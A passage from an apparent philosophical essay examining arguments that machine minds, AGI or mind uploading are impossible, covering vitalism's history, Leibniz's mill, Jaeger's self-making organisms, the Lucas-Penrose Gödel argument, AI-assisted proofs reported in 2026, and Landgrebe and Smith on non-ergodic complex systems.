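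The chemist Justus Liebig proposed a milder vitalism in 1842. He analysed metabolism as a series of chemical reactions and added a vital force to regulate them, because he knew of no chemical explanation for the regulation. He thought matter would show this force whenever its particles were arranged in the right way. Such a force would be another feature of matter, and if it obeyed computable laws, a computer could in principle simulate it. Wolfe (2022), in *Vitalism*, holds that the usual description of the doctrine fits the embryologist Hans Driesch but not vitalism in general.

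### Urea and yeast

In 1828 Friedrich Wöhler combined cyanic acid with ammonia. He expected a salt, ammonium cyanate, and got urea, which chemists knew only as a product of animals:

$$\mathrm{NH_4OCN \rightarrow CO(NH_2)_2}$$

Many chemistry textbooks credit this experiment with ending vitalism. Ramberg (2000), in *The Death of Vitalism and the Birth of Organic Chemistry*, shows that chemists of the time were instead excited that two very different substances could contain the same elements in the same proportions. Wöhler wrote to Jacob Berzelius with the news, but nine years later Berzelius was still describing a vital force in his own textbook, in an introduction that never mentions urea. The first known version of the textbook story dates from the 1840s.

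The textbook argument is also invalid. According to this argument, only a vital force can produce organic compounds, Wöhler made one without it, and therefore there is no vital force. But Wöhler's synthesis would show only that the first premise is false. Chemists distinguished "organic" substances such as urea from "organized" bodies such as a plant, and one could accept Wöhler's result while believing that a vital force built the plant. Wöhler himself raised a quibble about even the narrower conclusion. His ingredients had come from organic material, so a believer could say that something of life remained in them.

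Fermentation was a harder case for the chemists. Louis Pasteur found that sugar turned into alcohol only in the presence of living yeast, and called the process a "vital action". Some earlier evidence supported him. In 1846 the Berlin chemist Lüdersdorff had crushed yeast cells, added sugar to the pulp and seen "not one single bubble of gas".

Eduard Buchner succeeded in 1897. As Buchner, in *Alcoholic fermentation without yeast cells*, explains, he ground a kilogram of yeast with quartz sand and a fine powdery earth, squeezed the paste in a hydraulic press and collected half a litre of juice. When he mixed the juice with sugar solution, carbon dioxide began to bubble off within an hour and went on for days. The juice still worked after he had passed it through a filter fine enough to hold back every yeast cell. In his Nobel lecture, Buchner (1907), in *Cell-free fermentation*, added that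 toluene stops live yeast from fermenting sugar but does not stop the juice. He attributed the effect to an enzyme, which he called zymase. (Lüdersdorff had needed an hour to grind a single gram, and the juice loses its power quickly, which may be why he saw nothing.)

This refuted the claim that fermentation needs a living cell, but left open whether anything else could make the enzyme. Buchner acknowledged that nobody had yet prepared an enzyme in pure form. He said neither side had won, since enzymes are lifeless chemicals but micro-organisms produce them. Lüdersdorff's failure is a good example of the pessimist's mistake of concluding that something can't be done because nobody has done it.

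### Driesch's sea urchins

Vitalism lasted longest in the study of embryos, where biologists had to explain how a fairly uniform egg turns into an animal with all its parts in the right places. In 1888 Wilhelm Roux killed one cell of a two-celled frog embryo with a hot needle. In about a fifth of his trials, the other cell developed into half an embryo. Roux concluded that an embryo is a kind of mosaic, in which each division of the egg splits up the material that directs development, so each cell receives only the instructions for its own part.

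Driesch tried something similar with sea urchins in 1891. He shook two-celled embryos hard enough to kill one cell or separate the pair. At first the surviving cell divided as if its partner were still there, and by evening it had produced a hemisphere of about two hundred cells. The edge of the hemisphere then curled inwards, and by the next morning it had become a small but complete sphere. Driesch still expected half an animal at the next stage, but he got a whole larva, smaller than usual. In other experiments he squeezed eggs between glass plates, so that the first eight cells formed a flat sheet instead of two rings of four. This gave each nucleus the wrong neighbours, yet the larvae were normal.

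Driesch was right that these results refuted Roux's mosaic theory, at least for sea urchins. His argument for vitalism went further:

1. If development is mechanical, some arrangement of physical and chemical parts inside the embryo directs it.
2. Any large enough piece of the early embryo can develop into a whole animal, so every such piece must contain the complete arrangement.
3. These pieces overlap and vary in size, so each bit of the embryo would have to be able to serve as any part of the arrangement.
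4. No machine could be like that, because a machine has particular parts in particular places and does not survive having them removed or shuffled.
5. Therefore development is not mechanical.

Driesch had already denied that outside stimuli or the breakdown of some complex chemical could direct development. He concluded that a further factor must do so and named it "entelechy", a word he took from Aristotle. He admitted that this was a proof by elimination. Such a proof fails if it leaves out the correct alternative, and Driesch's did. He thought a machine that is the same in all its parts was absurd, but biologists later found something quite close to one. Every cell of an embryo carries a full copy of the genome, and signals between cells affect which genes each cell uses.

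Molecular biologists have since identified many of the signals in sea urchins, the animal Driesch studied. Ben-Tabou de-Leon (2016), in *Robustness and Accuracy in Sea Urchin Developmental Gene Regulatory Networks*, describes how one signalling pathway sets up the embryo's main axis and another its second axis, and how networks of genes that regulate one another preserve the body plan despite disturbances. Driesch had considered signals that spread inwards from the ends of a fragment, but dismissed them because sources acting independently would build both ends at full size and leave out the middle. The real signals do not act independently. *A deuterostome origin of the Spemann organiser* reports that one side of the sea urchin embryo produces a protein that inhibits a signal active elsewhere, and that larvae develop two back-to-belly axes when experimenters make embryos produce a molecule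 called Nodal in the wrong place.

None of this disproves entelechy, but it leaves very little for entelechy to explain. Bechtel and Richardson argue that vitalism failed because better mechanical theories came along, not because it was untestable, as philosophers often say. They point out that Pasteur and Driesch were accomplished experimenters and that vitalists were often right about the defects of the mechanical theories of their day.

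### Leibniz's mill

In 1714, Leibniz gave the best-known version of the corresponding doubt about minds. He imagined a machine that could think, feel and perceive, enlarged until a person could walk around inside it as in a mill. The visitor would find only "cogs and levers and so on pushing one another", in the translation that Rapaport quotes, and nothing to account for a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to something without parts, and so not to a machine.

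What the visitor sees is weak evidence that machines cannot perceive. Somebody walking through an enlarged pocket calculator would see switches opening and closing and nothing that looked like long division, yet calculators do long division. To recognise it, the visitor would have to know how the switches work together. Perception is different only if something about it would still be missing once the visitor understood how everything works. Many people find this plausible about feelings, though nobody does about long division. A visitor to an enlarged brain would find cells exchanging chemicals, so if the mill argument proves that machines cannot perceive, it also proves that brains cannot, unless brains contain something more.

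This argument is distinct from substance dualism, the view that mind and body are two different kinds of thing, though the two are easy to confuse. Rapaport discusses both under the heading of "vitalistic" arguments. But Descartes, the most famous substance dualist, gave the mechanical account of the body that the vitalists opposed, so one can be a dualist about minds without being a vitalist about life. The mill argument concludes only that mindless parts are not enough for a mind. A dualist can accept this and add a soul, while others might conclude that matter is never wholly mindless, or that experience is more basic than matter.

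Wesley J. Smith makes the dualist objection to uploading in *Your Mind Uploaded in a Computer Would Not Be You*, published in First Things. He argues that nobody could digitise an incorporeal soul, so an upload would merely impersonate life. This doesn't show that the upload would have no mind, because a dualist could suppose that a working emulation acquires a soul of its own. Even then, the upload would not be the person who hoped to wake up in the computer. Smith also offers materialists an argument that requires neither a soul nor a vital principle. He says emotions and the body affect one another in ways too complex for any computer to replicate.

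### Will mind go the way of life?

The usual reply to Leibniz is that people once found it equally hard to see how living matter could come from lifeless chemicals, even though it does. Rapaport regards the doubt about minds as an appeal to mystery that will lose its force once somebody shows how mindless parts can produce a mind.

Turing made a similar point in 1950 by comparing the mind to an onion. When researchers explain a mental operation mechanically, people say that it was not the real mind, only a skin to strip off, and they say the same about the next operation. Turing asked whether we would ever reach the real mind this way or would eventually come to "the skin which has nothing in it". In the second case, he said, the whole mind is mechanical, but he did not claim that anybody had got that far. Rapaport notes Turing's caveat, which people usually omit when they quote the passage,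 that the mechanical mind would not be a discrete-state machine (one that jumps between separate states, as a digital computer does).

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described in 1975 how the stripping might go. A programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English first divides the job among a committee of imaginary helpers, each fairly intelligent, with one to remember things, another to evaluate them and so on. The programmer then divides each helper's job among several stupider ones, and repeats this until the helpers only have to add, subtract or pick the larger of two numbers, which a simple device can do. Dennett's explanation ends because the helpers get stupider at every stage. The theory that we see because a little man in the head looks at the image on the retina leads to an endless explanation, because he would need an equally clever little man in his own head,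 and so on.

The division into helpers is a good answer to anyone who thinks an intelligent whole must have intelligent parts. But it does not show that every human ability can be divided this way; someone would have to demonstrate that for each one.

Chalmers objects that the analogy with life fails for experience. Vitalists doubted that physical mechanisms could perform certain functions, such as growth, reproduction and self-repair. They agreed with their opponents that these functions were what needed explaining, so finding the mechanisms that performed them settled the matter. The puzzle of experience is different, because you can grant that some mechanism does everything a brain does, including telling red from green and talking about the difference, and still ask why any of it feels like something. Discovering more mechanisms would not answer that question, because it arises even when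 every function has been explained.

The history supports Chalmers's account of what vitalists doubted. Bichat asked how tissue resists decay, Liebig what regulates metabolism, Pasteur what turns sugar into alcohol, and Driesch how half an embryo becomes a whole larva. These are all questions about what matter can do. Turing and Dennett were also writing about functions, where the analogy with vitalism holds, so their arguments are strong there but do not address conscious experience, which is Chalmers's concern.

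A defender of the analogy could say that our descendants may dismiss the puzzle of experience, just as we would dismiss a vitalist who complained that biologists had left out life itself after explaining every function of living things. But the vitalist has no evidence of "life itself" apart from those functions, whereas each of us seems to have evidence of experience just by having it. Some philosophers argue that this appearance is an illusion. They may be right, but to show it they need an argument about experience, which the history of biology does not provide.

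Chalmers still thinks a machine with the right organisation would be conscious. His objection removes only one reason for confidence, the belief that science has solved this sort of problem before.

### The argument from self-making organisms

Some biologists now argue that living things are not machines and that no algorithm captures what they do. In *The Cyborg Myth*, the text of a talk at the Medical University of Vienna, Jaeger (2026) uses this to argue against uploading. He draws on the theoretical biologists Robert Rosen, Howard Pattee and Stuart Kauffman and the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr.

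Jaeger defines a machine as a physical system whose functions a universal Turing machine can simulate perfectly. In a computer, he says, the software cannot rebuild the hardware that runs it. The software could run the factory that makes the hardware, but something would have to make the factory, and eventually somebody outside the system would have to step in. A cell takes in food and energy from outside, but it makes all of its own machinery, a property Jaeger calls "organizational closure". Its enzymes help to build protein chains, which fold into working proteins only if the fluid inside the cell has the right acidity and the right concentrations of various chemicals. Proteins in the cell's membrane maintain the fluid by letting substances through or pumping them. Those proteins and the enzymes are themselves chains that were built and folded in this way.

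He then argues that nobody could fully simulate such a system. Each process in the cell exists only because of the others, so one can define them only in terms of each other. The cell therefore keeps regenerating the rules that govern it, and nobody can list in advance all the states it might enter. A simulation can reproduce some of a cell's behaviour but will always miss some of its possible futures. Jaeger infers that nobody can write down everything a neuron does, so nobody could know that an artificial replacement did the same.

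The account of the cell is persuasive, but the inference from it to the limits of simulation is doubtful. Jaeger's example of a harmlessly circular definition is "the biggest fish in the pond", which picks out a fish by referring to a group that includes it. A program could find that fish by measuring every fish in the pond. Programs also routinely simulate things that depend on one another, such as populations of predators and prey, by updating each in small steps. Unpredictability doesn't prevent simulation either, since a computer can run any program even though no general method can predict which ones will stop (the halting problem). Jaeger credits Rosen with a mathematical proof that organisms are fundamentally different from machines, but also calls the result "Rosen's conjecture" and says it has caused controversy for years.

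By Sandberg and Bostrom's standard, an emulation only has to do something that the original brain might equally well have done, so it does not need a list of everything a brain might ever do. If it simulated the brain's molecules, nobody would need to list the functions of a neuron, because whatever the neuron did would follow from what its molecules did. This might take an absurd amount of computation, but Jaeger says that his limit is one of principle, so he needs a reason why a faithful simulation of the molecules would go wrong.

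The nearest he comes to one is his claim that physics and chemistry constrain but do not determine the relations among an organism's parts, because those relations depend on history and context. This could mean that the laws of physics alone do not determine what happens, because starting conditions and outside influences also matter. That is true, but it is also true of rivers, and a simulation handles it by starting in the right state and receiving the right inputs. Or it could mean that the laws, the complete physical state and the surroundings together leave open what the organism will do, in a way that chance does not explain. That would defeat any simulation, but it would require something other than physics to settle the outcome.

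### Is this vitalism?

Jaeger rejects the vitalist label. He says his account involves no life-giving force or essence, fits all the known laws of physics, and explains organisms by cause and effect among material processes. Wolfe (2017), in *Seminar on the History and Theory of Vitalism from Descartes to Canguilhem*, likewise sharply distinguishes recent "organizational" theories in biology from the older doctrine of vitalism.

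Jaeger is right to reject the label "vitalist" if it means someone who believes in a principle that is neither physical nor chemical, provided that he means only that history and context matter. Bechtel and Richardson also count as vitalism the view that living things have a distinctive organisation. Jaeger is a vitalist by that definition, but so is anyone who thinks that cells are organised differently from rocks, which makes the label a weak criticism.

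If Jaeger means that physics leaves the outcome open, he is much closer to Driesch. According to Bechtel and Richardson, Driesch also held that physical laws limit what can happen in an embryo without determining what does happen. Driesch saw that something else must then determine it, and he proposed entelechy. Jaeger proposes nothing of the kind, so he avoids vitalism, but his argument does not explain what determines the outcome. He could propose a physical law that determines what organisms do but that no computer can follow. That would rule out a perfect simulation without appealing to a vital principle, but he does not describe such a law.

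Others tie minds to living bodies without claiming that what organisms do cannot be computed. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, a paper for a machine-learning conference, hold that experience is more fundamental than matter and that only a living, self-maintaining body can be a subject of experience. On their view, an AI could at best be a "functional mimic". This is not vitalism either, since it adds no force to matter. But their argument depends largely on a definition. They use "consciousness" for an organism's process of living through events, which continues even in dreamless sleep, so by definition nothing that isn't alive is conscious. They reply to the suggestion that a machine might still have feelings in the ordinary sense by saying that such feelings would be so unrelated to ours that we should call them something else. A person deciding whether to upload would still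 want to know whether the upload would have any feelings, whatever we called them.

### What the objection would rule out

If thought needs an ingredient that no machine can have, machine thought is infeasible in principle. How much this objection rules out depends on what the ingredient does.

If a vital ingredient affects behaviour, as entelechy was supposed to, a simulation of only the brain's physics and chemistry would behave wrongly, and whole brain emulation would fail even as engineering. AGI might still be feasible, because machines can often do a job differently from living things. To exclude AGI, a vitalist would have to find a cognitive task that nothing could perform without the ingredient. Similar claims about chemistry have a poor record, since Wöhler made urea without a kidney and Buchner fermented sugar without living cells. If the ingredient obeyed laws, as Liebig's vital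 force was meant to, engineers might also be able to build it into a machine, as Chalmers suggests they could do with exotic physics.

If the ingredient is experience, and a machine could behave the same way without it, AGI is unaffected, since it is defined only by performance. Bekkers and Ciaunica more or less concede this, because their central thought experiment starts from an AI that mimics human emotion perfectly. An emulation could also behave exactly like the original person, but uploading would still fail because the emulation would experience nothing. Searle, who regards consciousness as a biological process, reaches the same conclusion without appealing to a vital principle.

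Jaeger goes further, saying that organisms can do things no algorithm ever will, and he dismisses talk of AGI as moot. But the capacities he names are selfhood, sentience and self-manufacture, none of which is a cognitive task. Landgrebe and Smith, who are materialists, similarly point out that machines do not produce their own energy or reproduce. Rapaport answers that it is not obvious why cognition would require this.

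Jaeger also leaves more room for artificial minds than his tone suggests. He allows that minds might exist in alien chemistries, and he directs his verdict at machines that keep software and hardware separate. An artificial system that built and maintained itself might therefore have a mind. This does little to support uploading, because copying a mind from a brain to a computer requires treating it as software, and Jaeger denies that a living thing has software that can be separated from the rest of it.

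## The claim that human thought is not computable

If some part of human thinking is uncomputable, no digital computer, however large or fast, could reproduce all of it. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued that mathematical thinking is uncomputable. They argued from a theorem, unlike the biologists who say that no algorithm captures life.

### What it takes to prove something uncomputable

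Rapaport explains that the usual way to prove a task uncomputable is to assume that a program for it exists and derive a contradiction. The proof that no program can solve the halting problem works this way. Failure to find a program does not prove that a task is uncomputable, and if every program for it would take too long, the task is only intractable.

The halting problem illustrates how this works. All programs can be numbered, and $C_q(n)$ denotes program $q$ running on the number $n$. The checker $A$ takes $q$ and $n$, and stops only when it has established that $C_q(n)$ runs for ever. It never makes a mistake, but it may run for ever itself.

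1. Give $A$ the same number twice. $A(n,n)$ is then a program that takes one number, so it appears somewhere in the list, say as program $k$. That means $C_k(n) = A(n,n)$.
2. Now let $n$ be $k$, so that $C_k(k) = A(k,k)$.
3. If $A(k,k)$ stopped, it would have established that $C_k(k)$ runs for ever. But $C_k(k)$ is the same run, and it has just stopped, which is a contradiction.
4. So $A(k,k)$ never stops. It follows that $C_k(k)$ runs for ever and that $A$ never establishes this.

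Every checker that makes no mistakes therefore misses at least one program that runs for ever. Someone who follows this proof seems to know that $C_k(k)$ runs for ever, which $A$ cannot establish. Lucas and Penrose both build on this. But the person knows this only if they know that $A$ makes no mistakes, and most of the debate is about that condition.

### Lucas's argument

Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, is about formal systems, which consist of axioms and fixed rules for deriving theorems. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. For any consistent system that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence $G$ that amounts to "$G$ has no proof in this system". If the system proved $G$, it could also prove that $G$ has a proof, which would contradict $G$. A consistent system therefore cannot prove $G$,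 so $G$ is true. His second theorem shows that no such system can prove its own consistency.

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the first theorem to argue that minds are not machines:

1. A machine has a finite number of built-in assumptions and types of operation. We can write the assumptions down as axioms and the operations as rules, so whatever the machine can produce as true is a theorem of some formal system.
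2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, this system has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
3. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true.
4. So for every machine there is something that a mind can do and the machine cannot.
5. Therefore no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

Lucas thinks that adding a randomising device would not help, because it could only choose between steps that the rules already allow.

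Turing replied to this sort of argument in 1950, saying that a person who finds a question one machine cannot answer has not beaten all machines, since another machine might answer it. Lucas says this misses the point, because a mechanist has to name one machine that can do everything a mind can do, and any machine the mechanist names will fail on some sentence. Similarly, there is no largest number, because for any number you name there is a larger one.

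According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if Lucas is right then it is impossible even in principle to build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans. Lucas's own conclusion is narrower, because his argument rules out any mind that consists in running a program, including an emulation on a digital computer, but not every artificial mind. He allowed that a sufficiently complicated artefact might cease to be predictable from its parts and might answer Gödel's question correctly. He said that its makers would then have created a mind, but that it would no longer count as a machine.

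### Do people know that they are consistent?

The third step is the weakest. Gödel's reasoning shows only that $G$ is true *if* the system is consistent, and the system can prove that conditional too. To do better than the machine, a person must also know that the system is consistent.

People often can't tell whether a formal system is consistent. Suppose we add the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, to ordinary arithmetic as an axiom. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a certain program, which searches for a counterexample, never stops. If the hypothesis were false, the program would find a counterexample, arithmetic could confirm it, and the enlarged system would be inconsistent. If the hypothesis is true, the enlarged system is consistent, assuming that ordinary arithmetic is sound. So the Gödel sentence of this system is true exactly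 if the Riemann hypothesis is. Any logician could have written that sentence down, but until November 2026 nobody could tell whether it was true.

Lucas replies that he doesn't need to judge whether arbitrary systems are consistent, only whether a machine that somebody puts forward as a model of the mind is, and such a machine is consistent if we are. His argument therefore depends on our knowing that we are consistent. Hilary Putnam suggested to him that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas replied that our contradictions are mistakes, which we correct when we notice them, and that people are selective about what they assert, whereas an inconsistent system can prove anything. He added that we have to assume our own consistency if we are to think at all.

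These are good reasons to believe that people are fairly reliable, but a machine could have the same reasons. It could notice that it corrects its contradictions and conclude that it is probably consistent. That confidence could be well founded even though Gödel's second theorem rules out a proof of consistency within the system. Our own confidence has also been wrong. As Lucas acknowledges, the ordinary way of thinking about sets seemed perfectly sensible but turned out to be inconsistent.

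### Machines that change their rules

Another reply is that a machine need not stick to one system. It could add its own Gödel sentence as a new axiom, then add the Gödel sentence of the enlarged system, and so on. Lucas convincingly answers that the procedure for adding axioms is itself a fixed rule, so the machine as a whole still corresponds to one formal system, which has its own Gödel sentence.

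Lucas is less convincing about a proposal from the logician Hartley Rogers, who imagined a machine that provisionally accepts unproved conjectures and drops them if they lead to contradictions. Lucas says that such a machine either follows rules, in which case Gödel's method applies to it, or proceeds at random, in which case it would not seem intelligent. But as he notes himself, Gödel's method requires only that a program could list the sentences the machine adds. A program could list everything that Rogers's machine ever asserts, but the list would include its mistakes and might well be inconsistent. The assertions that the machine never withdraws may be consistent, but there may be no program that can list them, because it may be impossible to tell in advance which ones will survive.

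Human mathematicians seem to work more like Rogers's machine than like a formal system. In a 1951 lecture that Rapaport quotes, Turing suggested that mathematicians' ability to hit on an entirely new method comes with the danger of making mistakes. Mathematicians also learn from one another, and a machine could do that too. Lucas could treat the whole community as one larger system, but then somebody would have to know that the community was consistent.

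### Penrose's extension

Penrose developed the argument in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Penrose (1996) replies to nine critics of the second book and restates its main conclusion, that mathematicians do not establish truths by using "a knowably sound algorithm". A sound algorithm yields only truths. Chalmers (1995), one of those critics, accepts this conclusion in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* but denies that it threatens AI, because our reasoning might follow a sound algorithm that we cannot recognise as sound.

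Penrose thinks that we would recognise an algorithm that captured our mathematical reasoning, because its axioms and rules would have to be ones we find obviously correct. Chalmers objects that the algorithm might be a simulation of an entire brain, which takes in a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no". A logician could convert this simulation into axioms and rules, but the rules might be as complicated as the brain, and nobody could check them just by reading them.

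Penrose also doubts that natural selection could have produced such an algorithm, since advanced mathematics was of no use to our remote ancestors. He suggests that evolution instead favoured a general ability to understand, which he takes to be non-computational. However, a general ability to reason could have produced advanced mathematics as a by-product whether or not it was computational, so the point favours neither side.

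His newer argument doesn't require anyone to inspect the algorithm:

1. Suppose that a formal system $F$ captures every method of proof available to me, or "I am $F$" for short.
2. I trust my methods of proof, so $F$ must be sound. Let $F'$ be $F$ together with the statement "I am $F$". Then $F'$ must be sound as well.
3. So the Gödel sentence of $F'$ is true, and $F'$ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just established that sentence by my own methods, together with the supposition that I am $F$. Those are exactly the resources of $F'$.
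5. This is a contradiction, so I am not $F$.

Chalmers considers this much more challenging than Lucas's argument, but thinks the contradiction comes from step 2. Imagine a reasoner who draws logical consequences, knows what it believes and is certain that it is consistent. One can construct a sentence $G$ that is equivalent to "I do not believe $G$". If the reasoner believed $G$, it would also believe that it believed $G$, and would therefore hold contradictory beliefs. Since it is certain that it is consistent, it concludes that it does not believe $G$. But that is equivalent to $G$, so it now believes $G$ and has contradicted itself. This derivation does not depend on the reasoner being a computer. Being certain of one's own consistency is enough to produce the contradiction, so Penrose cannot attribute it to the assumption that he is $F$.

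Penrose replies that the contradiction disappears if we consider only statements of the form "this particular computation never stops." He describes an imaginary reasoner that asserts all the true statements of this form and no others. It can trust itself because the sentence that causes the contradiction does not have this form, so the reasoner never asserts it.

This shows that trusting oneself need not be contradictory. But Penrose's imaginary reasoner is not a computer, and a computer still faces the problem. Saying that a formal system is consistent is equivalent to saying that a search for contradictions among its theorems never stops, which is a statement of the permitted kind. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system cannot prove that statement about itself.

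A computationalist can therefore say that we are confident in our methods but have not proved them sound. Step 4 then fails, because I have given good reasons to believe the Gödel sentence of $F'$ but have not proved it. Penrose warns that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, all of science would collapse. But one can believe that mathematics is sound without claiming to have proved it, and scientists routinely rely on claims they have not proved. According to Rapaport, most logicians think Lucas and Penrose are wrong.

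### Physics that no computer can simulate

Penrose believes that the brain obeys physical laws, so if thinking is not computable, some physical law must also be non-computable. Randomness would not be enough, because a computer with a source of random numbers can imitate a random process. He looks for such a law in quantum theory.

A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several states. In the standard theory, a measurement leaves the system in one of them, at random. Penrose proposes that a superposition is unstable even when nobody measures it. If its states differ in how mass is arranged, each gives space-time a slightly different shape, and after a certain time the superposition collapses into one of them. He suggests that this collapse follows a non-computable law. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff propose that it happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes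 inside cells. Each collapse might alter the strength of the connections among thousands of neurons at once.

In 1996 Penrose wrote that the new theory had yet to be discovered, and that his reasons for expecting it to be non-computable were "admittedly far from conclusive". There was no direct evidence that the activity his proposal required occurred in microtubules, and he agreed that it was very hard to see how a superposition could extend across many separate neurons. Other physicists had proposed similar theories in which the selection is random.

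The argument from Gödel also makes the missing law harder to find. Logicians study imaginary "oracle" machines, computers that can look up the answer to the halting problem. Penrose accepts that his argument applies to these machines too, and to a long series of more powerful ones, so the law would have to go beyond them all. The argument might therefore prove too much, since it seems to count against almost any definite law of thought, computable or not.

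If a non-computable physical law governed the brain, Deutsch's principle that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system would be false, and emulating the brain on a computer would be infeasible in principle. AGI might still be feasible in machines that used the same physics. But as Chalmers notes, someone who rejects the argument from Gödel has little reason to think that physics is non-computable.

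### The idealised mathematician

Rapaport points out that "cognition" is too informal a notion for a proof of this kind. Anyone who wants such a proof must therefore first choose one ability and define it precisely. Lucas and Penrose chose the ability to see that arithmetical statements are true. Arithmetical truth is precisely defined, but what people can see to be true is not. Penrose means whatever mathematicians could establish in principle, with their mistakes corrected, and no actual mathematician has that ability. Even a valid proof about this ideal mathematician would leave open whether real people are similar enough for it to apply to them.

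The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a related argument against Penrose, that everything a person says in a lifetime is finite and a program can produce any finite output, if only by storing it. Penrose answered that a table of replies to every possible conversation would need exponentially more storage than the person has, and that whoever filled in the mathematical answers would need to understand mathematics. These are serious objections to building the table, but in the terms used here, the first concerns tractability and the second technical feasibility. They don't show that a program with the right outputs is impossible in principle.

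The computer scientist Aaron Sloman holds that digital computers cannot replicate an ancient kind of spatial reasoning, and his example doesn't involve Gödel. He asks how the numbers of corners, edges and faces change when you slice one corner off a solid with flat faces. A cube, for instance, goes from 8 corners to 10, from 12 edges to 15 and from 6 faces to 7. Many people can work this out by picturing the cut. Rapaport discusses the example and replies that AI has to reach the same results but doesn't have to reach them in the same way.

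### The AI proofs of 2026

Apart from arguments about logic, one reason to doubt that machines could do mathematics was that, for most of the history of computing, they only did calculations while people came up with the ideas. In 1996, Penrose predicted that sensitive enough questioning would eventually expose a computer that lacked genuine understanding, at least in most cases.

That doubt is now very hard to maintain. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), the company wrote its results entirely in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In October, OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of other open questions. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's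 AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean long, and that independent mathematicians used several proof-checkers to confirm the next day that every step was valid.

People contributed to these results. The Navier–Stokes announcement set off a dispute about how much credit human mathematicians deserved. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler setting, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Claude's suggestion is still the sort of contribution that people used to call insight, since the problem had been open for 167 years.

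De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a proof should be intelligible and give people understanding, which they say the AI proofs do not. The Riemann proof is hard to read. Alpöge's attempt at a version for humans exceeded 250,000 pages, according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Their complaint is reasonable as a point about what mathematicians want from a proof, but it doesn't help the case against AGI, which is defined by performance. If machines can help to settle such mathematical questions without insight, lacking insight is less of a handicap than the sceptics supposed.

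The results of 2026 do not affect the logical argument. A Lean proof is a derivation in one fixed formal system, and if that system is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence that cannot be derived from its axioms. Proving more or harder theorems in Lean does not change that. Lucas could have accepted every one of these results, since he expected machines to outdo people in most respects and claimed only that each machine would fail at one task, seeing that its own Gödel sentence is true. The objections to his argument do not depend on the results either. They concern whether people can do that task, and nobody has shown that a person can see the truth of the Gödel sentence of a system that captures their own reasoning.

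### Can a general intelligence certify itself?

*The Relativity of AGI*, published in January 2026, uses related mathematics to argue for a different limit. It defines AGI as a property of an agent's behaviour, relative to a specified range of tasks, a way of scoring them and a budget of resources. It applies Rice's theorem, a generalisation of the halting problem. The theorem states that if some programs have a certain behavioural property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property. The paper concludes that no computable procedure can certify AGI correctly in every case, including one that an agent runs on itself or other agents. It infers that plans for an AI to improve itself repeatedly are ill-conceived if they rely on the AI verifying that each new version is generally intelligent.

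This result limits the verification of AGI and doesn't show that AGI is impossible. The proof assumes that at least one agent has AGI and at least one lacks it. If AGI were impossible, testing for it would be trivial, because a program that always answered "no" would always be right.

The result also leaves room for verification in particular cases. No program can decide for every program whether it stops, but anyone can see that a program consisting of the single instruction "stop" does. Similarly, someone might prove that a particular design is generally intelligent, or gather strong evidence by testing it. The paper's theorem is also open to some doubt, because Rice's theorem concerns programs that may run forever, while the agents in the paper all work within a fixed budget. A certifier with a larger budget could run them on many of the tasks. Nor does being intelligent require a general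 test for intelligence, since people are intelligent without one.

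## The claim that intelligence cannot be modelled or learned

Someone can accept that the brain is an ordinary physical system, reject the arguments of Lucas and Penrose, and still believe that AGI is impossible. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith are materialists of this kind. They argue that nobody will ever obtain a mathematical model of human intelligence good enough for a computer to run. Saba (2022), in a review with the same title as their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, called the book perhaps the strongest argument anyone had made against AGI. A group led by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij, by contrast, accepts that thinking is computation but claims to have proved that no machine could learn to behave like a person from examples in any realistic amount of time.

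### Complex systems and misleading averages

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, distinguish complex systems from "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. A complex system evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings so that it never settles into equilibrium, and behaves differently in different contexts. Its parts depend on one another, several physical forces act on them at once, and the range of states it can be in changes. Landgrebe and Smith hold that a human being in a natural and social environment is such a system, and that holding a conversation or adapting to a new situation depends on the whole system.

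The formal part of their argument concerns one property of complex systems, which is that they are non-ergodic. A process is ergodic, with respect to some quantity $X$, if following a single run for long enough gives the same average as looking across all possible runs:

$$\frac{X(1) + X(2) + \cdots + X(T)}{T} \;\longrightarrow\; E[X] \quad \text{as } T \text{ grows}$$

Here $X(t)$ is the value at step $t$ of one run, $T$ is the number of steps, and $E[X]$ is the average over all possible runs. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of an idealised bottle of water at rest. Over time, each molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle, so the history of one molecule matches a snapshot of them all. If somebody heats or shakes the bottle, this is no longer true.

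They take a simple non-ergodic example from Ole Peters's work on economics. A player repeatedly tosses a fair coin, which multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average factor is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6) = 1.05$$

so wealth seems to grow by 5% a round. Suppose that the player starts with £100. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are £225, £90, £90 and £36. Their average is £110.25, which is indeed two rounds of 5% growth, but three of the four results are losses.

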